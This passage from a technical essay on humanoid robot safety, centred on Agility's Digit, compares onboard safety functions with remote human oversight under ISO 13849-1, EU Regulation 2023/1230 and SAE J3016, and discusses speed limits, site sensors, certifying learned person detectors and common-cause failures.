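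A safety function must be reliable as well as fast. Digit's safety controller is rated performance level d under ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls. IEC 61508, a more general standard, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. SIL 2 is equivalent to level d, and SIL 3 to level e. Level e is the highest performance level and requires less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

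Under ISO 13849-1, a safety function's required performance level depends on how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A fast hazard leaves people no time to avoid it, so it requires level e if the injury would be serious and exposure is frequent. A slower hazard that people could avoid would require only level d for the same severity and exposure.

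A remote human cannot come close to these figures. If a dangerous situation arises once every 1,000 hours and the operator misses one in ten, there is one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. Level d permits at most one every million hours.

### What the rules expect of a person

Machine-safety standards treat a manual emergency stop as a backup. An early edition of the emergency stop standard ISO 13850 (ISO, 1996) ruled out using the stop in place of other safeguards. The current edition (ISO, 2015) describes the stop as complementary to other protective measures and requires that a single human action trigger it.

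The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which governs the safety of machinery sold in the EU from 20 January 2027, requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". They must also stop the hazard without creating new risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. This seems to allow a humanoid to sit down before its power goes off.

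The same regulation is stricter about power and network failures. Neither may lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. A humanoid that collapses while carrying a box when its battery cuts out appears to break this rule. A general clause allows a design to fall short of an objective that current technology cannot meet, but the design must come as close as possible. Makers of humanoids will presumably rely on this clause, but an inspector could reasonably ask why the robot has no backup battery.

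The European Union allows a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do this only while they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when it is carrying out the supervisor's orders. Depending on the risk assessment, it must also work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles near it, or both.

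A machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive, so a robot that loses its link probably has to stop. Because a network failure must not create a hazard, a humanoid has to stop without falling.

These rules do not allow a supervisor to steer the robot through its work. A remote human who does so is presumably a driver, since the regulation's definition of a driver includes someone guiding a machine by remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no valid signal arrives within a set time. A warehouse humanoid that normally works alone but sometimes hands control to a remote driver would need to meet both sets of requirements.

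Road vehicles fall outside this regulation, but SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines terms for self-driving cars, divides the work in much the same way. It uses "fallback" to mean the response when a system fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, not a remote person. That response is either to keep driving or to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

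At level 3, a person must be ready to perform the fallback, and the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking them to. At level 4, the car must be able to perform the fallback alone. Its designers may let a remote driver perform it when that is safe, or may forbid this to reduce the risk of a crash. SAE International defines remote assistance as providing only information or advice. In one example, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a remote assistant tells it that the object is an empty bag.

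A level 4 car must be able to perform the fallback everywhere it operates. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) gives the example of a car that can pull onto the shoulder but fails on a bridge without one. That car is still level 3, because it can't guarantee a safe stop. By the same reasoning, a humanoid that can sit down safely only on a clear, level floor still depends on a person when it is on stairs.

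A company that claims level 4 under J3016 can't rely on a remote human to get the car out of danger, though J3016 only defines the levels and doesn't require any company to build a level 4 car. AVSC (2023), an industry group's guidance on remote assistance, likewise calls for the car to reach a minimal risk condition when it meets something it wasn't designed for, and describes remote help as guidance without direct control.

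### Removing the hazard

Slower robots, lighter arms or barriers could remove the fast hazards and make fast reactions unnecessary. This is often the best solution, and the European Union requires manufacturers to try it first. They must eliminate hazards or minimise risks through the design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks.

A lighter arm gives limited protection. In the earlier example, the hand's effective mass was only 0.6 kg, so most of the robot's 5 kg hardly affected the blow. By Zanella and colleagues' formula, halving the arm's effective mass to 2.5 kg raises the speed limit for a free hand only from 1.40 to 1.47 m/s. For a trapped hand, where the full mass counts, the limit rises from 0.23 to 0.32 m/s. A lighter arm does not make a dropped box less dangerous, and it only slightly reduces the energy of a falling 48 kg robot.

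A low speed limit works better, but if it is only a setting in the policy's software, a fault in that software can remove it. The safety controller should therefore measure the speed of the joints itself and stop the arm if they move too fast. This is still an onboard safety function, though a much simpler one than a reflex.

Barriers remove most of the danger to people as long as everyone stays outside, but someone eventually has to go in to clear a jam or fetch a fallen box. If the robot needs 2.2 seconds to stop and sit down, a person who walks through the gate as the stop begins could be 3.5 m inside before the robot is seated. When people can reach the danger before it has ended, the EU regulation requires a gate that stays locked until the danger has ended. For a humanoid, the gate should unlock only once the robot is sitting.

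Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot would trivially meet the safety standards if it stayed switched off. Lowering a robot's speed limit reduces the work it gets done, so a company under pressure to deliver will want to raise the limit again. An onboard detector that lifts the limit when nobody is near would ease that pressure.

### Limits set in advance by a remote human

A remote human can also reduce fast hazards by acting early. An operator who knows a shift is about to end can slow the robots, or reroute those carrying heavy boxes, before the aisles fill with people. This requires thinking minutes ahead rather than reacting quickly, and it may prevent more injuries than any stop button.

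The robot should still apply the limit itself. The simplest arrangement is to make the slower speed the default and let the operator grant a higher one for, say, ten minutes at a time. The robot then slows down when the permission expires, even if the link has failed. If the operator had to send a command to slow it, a lost link would leave the robot moving fast among people.

The operator also shouldn't be able to raise the speed above what the safety controller permits. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard. A remote operator can still make the robot more cautious than its designers required.

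### Safety equipment on site

Equipment off the robot can also be fast. A pendant in the same building or a sensor on the ceiling avoids the long-distance network and may keep working when the outside connection fails. This is a good objection to requiring every safety function to be onboard. The five-step procedure allows for such equipment because it excludes only safeguards that depend on the failed link.

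A ceiling sensor can be better than an onboard one, since it can detect people the robot can't see yet. Suppose a sensor above the blind corner needs 0.1 seconds to detect someone and the local radio takes 0.05 seconds to pass on the warning. A humanoid walking at 1 m/s then needs about 3.1 m between itself and the person to stop before they meet, compared with 2.9 m if it detects the person with its own sensors. The extra 0.2 m hardly matters if those sensors would have detected the person at only 0.6 m.

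The robot still has to handle the loss of the ceiling sensor's signal. The sensor should send a message several times a second even when the aisle is empty, and the robot should slow down and stay away from the corner if the messages stop. The sensor can then improve on the onboard protection without becoming a new way for the robot to fail.

FORT Robotics, Agility's partner on Digit 5, already sells equipment of this kind. FORT Robotics (2026) announced a wearable wireless emergency stop, arguing that fixed buttons are less effective now that more machines move around. FORT Robotics (2023) described a SIL 3-certified controller that can order several machines at once to stop, pause, crawl or respond to a fire alarm. Both sources are company announcements. Neither Koetsier nor Agility gives response times for the system planned for Digit 5.

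A stop button worn by someone near the robot removes the video delay but not the person's reaction time. If the wearer takes 1.42 seconds to press it, a humanoid walking at 1 m/s covers about 2 m before it stands still, compared with 3.3 m for the slow remote response. The button therefore helps someone who is watching the robot approach, but it doesn't help against an impact, a slip or a fall.

The SIL 3 rating limits how often the equipment may fail dangerously, which for a stop signal usually means failing to stop the machine. A lost connection that causes a stop counts as a safe failure, even for a humanoid that falls when it stops, as an earlier Digit did. The rating covers only the equipment, not how quickly the wearer presses the button.

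### Certifying a learned detector

The hardest objection concerns cameras that use neural networks to detect people. If onboard protection depends on a network whose errors nobody can fully predict, it may be no safer than a remote human, and it may stop the robot when nobody is near it.

Testing alone can't show that a robot detects people reliably enough. Suppose a robot meets people 20 times an hour and a missed detection would always be dangerous. To satisfy performance level d, the detector could miss at most one person in 20 million encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60 million encounters without a miss. Simulation could provide that many, but the results would be valid only if the simulated people looked and behaved like real ones, including those who crouch behind a pallet or carry a box in front of their face.

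EU law requires an independent assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The regulation's definitions don't cover that phrase, so it is unclear whether it includes a detector that no longer learns after leaving the factory. If not, the detector may fall under the ordinary category for devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess products in that category themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

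EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that those standards don't exist yet for AI in machinery. In July 2026, the EU decided to move its technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the machinery rules. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to do so. Agility plans to start general sales of Digit 5 at the end of 2027, so a European customer could receive one before the detailed requirements exist. The basic safety requirements apply in the meantime.

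International guidance is also incomplete. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, builds on it. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same two uses in the scope of the series, along with using AI to design safety functions. The part containing worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and similarly found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

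Agility Robotics, which contributes to TS 22440, argues that developers should measure how well a safety model performs, including how well the system detects the model's failures, and keep monitoring it after deployment in case conditions change or its performance declines. Both practices are sensible, but monitoring is limited because a robot that fails to detect someone usually doesn't record the miss. The company needs another sensor or a reported near miss to find out about it.

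The better reply to the objection is to pair the learned detector with a simple laser scanner. The scanner can't tell a person from a pallet, but it measures distance directly and is much easier to certify. The learned detector can slow the robot when someone is still several metres away, and the scanner can stop it if anything comes too close. The designer can then claim a high reliability rating for the scanner and treat the learned detector as an extra. This works only if the scanner's range is long enough for the robot to stop in time, which is harder to achieve with a humanoid than with an arm.

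False alarms waste little time if the robot stops in a controlled way. Two ten-second stops an hour take up about 0.6% of the working day. But a humanoid can fall when it stops. If one controlled stop in 10,000 ended in a fall, two false alarms an hour would cause a fall every 5,000 hours. When a detection is uncertain, the robot should therefore slow down first and stop only if the person comes closer or the detection remains uncertain. Frequent false alarms also tempt staff to switch the detector off, so the false alarm rate affects safety as well as productivity.

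### Separate computers, sensors and power

A second safeguard adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose a learned detector misses one person in 1,000 and a laser scanner misses one in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated, both fail in one encounter in 10 million. But if 1% of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the scanner, such as a shelf hiding the person, both fail in about one encounter in 100,000, a hundred times as often.

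A protection therefore shouldn't share the computer, sensors or power supply whose failure it guards against.

| Failure | Protection lost with it | Protection that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| The main computer freezes | A speed limit in the policy's software | A separate safety controller with its own speed measurements |
| Dust or glare blinds the cameras | The learned person detector and the remote human's view | A laser scanner, pressure-sensitive padding |
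| The main battery cuts out | Balance control, powered grip | A backup battery, brakes that close without power |
| The network link fails | Remote advice and remote stop | All onboard functions, on-site equipment with its own link |

The computer is the easiest of these to separate. Agility Robotics says Digit's safety controller can step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It couldn't do so reliably if both ran on one processor, because a fault that froze the main control software might freeze the safety software too.

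Sensors are harder to duplicate, because each one adds weight and cost. But two functions that read the same sensor share its errors. If the tilt sensor drifts by 5°, the balance policy leans the robot over to correct an error that isn't there, and a fall predictor using the same reading registers the robot as upright. A second tilt sensor would reveal a discrepancy, but the robot would need a third source, such as the pressure under its feet, to determine which sensor was wrong. Two learned detectors can also fail together, even on separate cameras and computers, if both learned from the same images and neither can recognise a person lying on the floor.

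Power matters more for a humanoid than for most robots because a humanoid needs energy to stop safely. SAE International describes a level 4 car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition. If a humanoid needed 2 kW for three seconds to stop and sit, its backup would have to supply 6 kJ. A phone battery holds several times as much energy but can't deliver it nearly fast enough, so the robot would need cells or capacitors built for short bursts. The backup would also need its own wiring to the legs, since a short circuit in shared wiring could disable both supplies.

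Because a remote operator is independent of the robot's software, they may notice that the robot is doing the wrong thing when none of its programs has detected a fault. But the operator usually watches through the robot's own cameras. A dirty lens that hides a child from the detector may also hide the child from the operator, however quickly the operator can respond.
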